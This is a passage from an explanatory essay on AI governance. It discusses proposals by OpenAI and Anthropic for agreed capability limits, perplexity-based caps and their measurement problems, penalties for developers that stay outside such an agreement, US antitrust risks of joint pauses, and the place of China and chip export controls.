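On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on this by calling for developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Developers would pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman argued that without such an agreement, cautious developers would fall behind, and said OpenAI's September pause had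 come "at a real competitive cost". They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

Anthropic replied to Pachocki's article on 4 December, twelve days after it appeared. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind", so disclosure spread quickly, but neither company has yet accepted a limit.

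Kaplan objects that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes a model capable, be easy for companies to game, and push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that loss doesn't measure. OpenAI's own figures support the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores although they appeared almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

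Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this gap using models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a combined benchmark index rose about half as fast (52%, 95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) as among the best of these models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that it may not hold, and a cap would itself encourage companies to put more effort into other kinds of improvement.

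Comparing developers is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats a long word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, while another splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4. Both predict the word equally well, but the first scores 16 per token and the second scores 4. Measuring per character would remove this difference, though the developers would still need to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

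Some alternatives limit what developers do rather than how capable their models are. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research. In his latest essay, Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. An inspector with access to a company's computers could check compliance with either rule more easily than a judgement about a model's safety.

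### Penalties that could work on AI developers

To get a developer to join, a penalty has to cost it more than it gains by staying out. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $10 billion a year by ignoring a slowdown that the club's members have agreed to. If member governments stop buying its services and it loses $1 billion in profit, it will still stay out. If they ban it from selling to anyone in their countries and it loses $15 billion, it will join.

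Denying an outsider chips is probably the most powerful penalty, because every frontier developer needs them and few companies can make them. It might also cost club members less than a tariff, which makes imports more expensive for their own consumers. When chips are scarce, members can use the ones the outsider would have bought.

Cloud companies could similarly refuse to rent computing power to developers outside the club. Some of these companies build or invest in competing models, so an outsider would have reason to suspect their motives. A joint refusal could also break antitrust law, so governments would probably have to impose this penalty.

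Government purchasing is easier to use, since a government can write safety requirements into its own contracts. In 2026, however, the American government used its purchasing power to penalise restraint when it expelled Anthropic for refusing two military uses. A company deciding whether to join an AI club would have to consider that the same government might later punish it for the restraint the club required.

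A law that barred companies from selling a frontier model unless they followed the common limit would affect even developers that sell little to governments. California similarly controls which cars dealers may sell there. Amodei wants governments to be able to block both commercial releases and internal uses of dangerous models. If they could block only releases, a developer could give up sales for a while and use its best model to build a stronger one. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also wants any federal law to set a minimum that individual states can exceed.

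Such a law would turn a club into ordinary regulation for the developers it covers, but it would not cover a company that trains and sells its models abroad.

### Antitrust law

American antitrust law could prevent developers from forming a club without government help. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but condemn some kinds whatever the reasons for them. Agreements to limit output are among these, and a joint pause is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

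Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others stop work on similar models. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

| Form of the scheme | Antitrust risk | What makes others pause |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement | Public pressure |
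| Each has a separate contract with the same auditor | Higher, because one company's failed test still stops the others | The auditor |
| Developers sign a formal agreement | Highest, because a court could treat it as a ban on output | Duties to each other |

Commitment, notification, verification and penalties all make a pause more likely to hold, but they are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

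Safety may not be an accepted defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that they had banned competitive bidding to protect the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to pauses triggered by tests, because the harm from AI could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't customers. But a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss. A friendly federal administration can't remove that risk, because state attorneys general can sue too.

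Pachocki's version of OpenAI's proposal carries less legal risk than Altman and Brockman's later one. Kaplan describes Pachocki's version as a plan for companies to adopt common limits individually, whereas Altman and Brockman want companies to agree on limits. But if several companies announced the same limit after discussing it, a court might still infer an agreement.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have asked for comments on new guidance about cooperation between competitors. They could use it to explain when courts should weigh the benefits of a safety pause before judging it. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a legal duty to stop aren't conspiring with each other. He doesn't want a general exemption for AI companies, because they could use safety as cover for ordinary collusion.

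### China outside the club

An American law could bind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Chinese developers. The United States already restricts Chinese developers' access to advanced chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. He also said Anthropic had stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic attributes part of the democracies' lead in computing power to export controls.

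The chip export controls penalise outsiders but give them little reason to join a club, because a Chinese developer that slowed down and admitted inspectors would still be unable to buy the chips. The controls therefore resemble the unconditional import charges that achieved little in Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, except that they can slow China's progress directly. To work as a club penalty, they would have to be loosened for developers that accepted the limit, which would let those developers catch up.

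Amodei wants to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls". The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes his earlier essay, from June, as a plan for an alliance of democracies that shuts out autocracies. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also supports three bills aimed at restraining China, one of them on chip security.

Amodei thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build the most powerful AI first, so the American lead limits how long they can slow down by themselves. He still thinks this time is worth having, because an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could let researchers greatly reduce the risk. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

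Lifland thinks the risk would remain too high because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, so the slowdown he considers necessary would outlast the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

The time needed for safety work therefore matters as much as the size of the United States' lead. Suppose the lead is 12 months and export controls extend it to 18. If the necessary safety work takes 15 months, democracies can finish it without China's agreement. If it takes five years, their lead will be gone after 18 months, and they will have to choose between accepting the risk, letting China pass them and making a deal with China.

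The measures companies have proposed so far would use up little of that lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept it up while progress was fastest. Delaying one pre-training run by six weeks, as Anthropic has done, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days in the project's model, because other research continues. All these estimates are very uncertain.

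The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could help each country learn about dangers the other has found, but it doesn't limit anyone's AI development. A deal to slow development would need much more, including a way for each country to check the other's data centres.

If talks with China fail, Lifland's advice comes closer to Amodei's. Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, and slow China down by other means.
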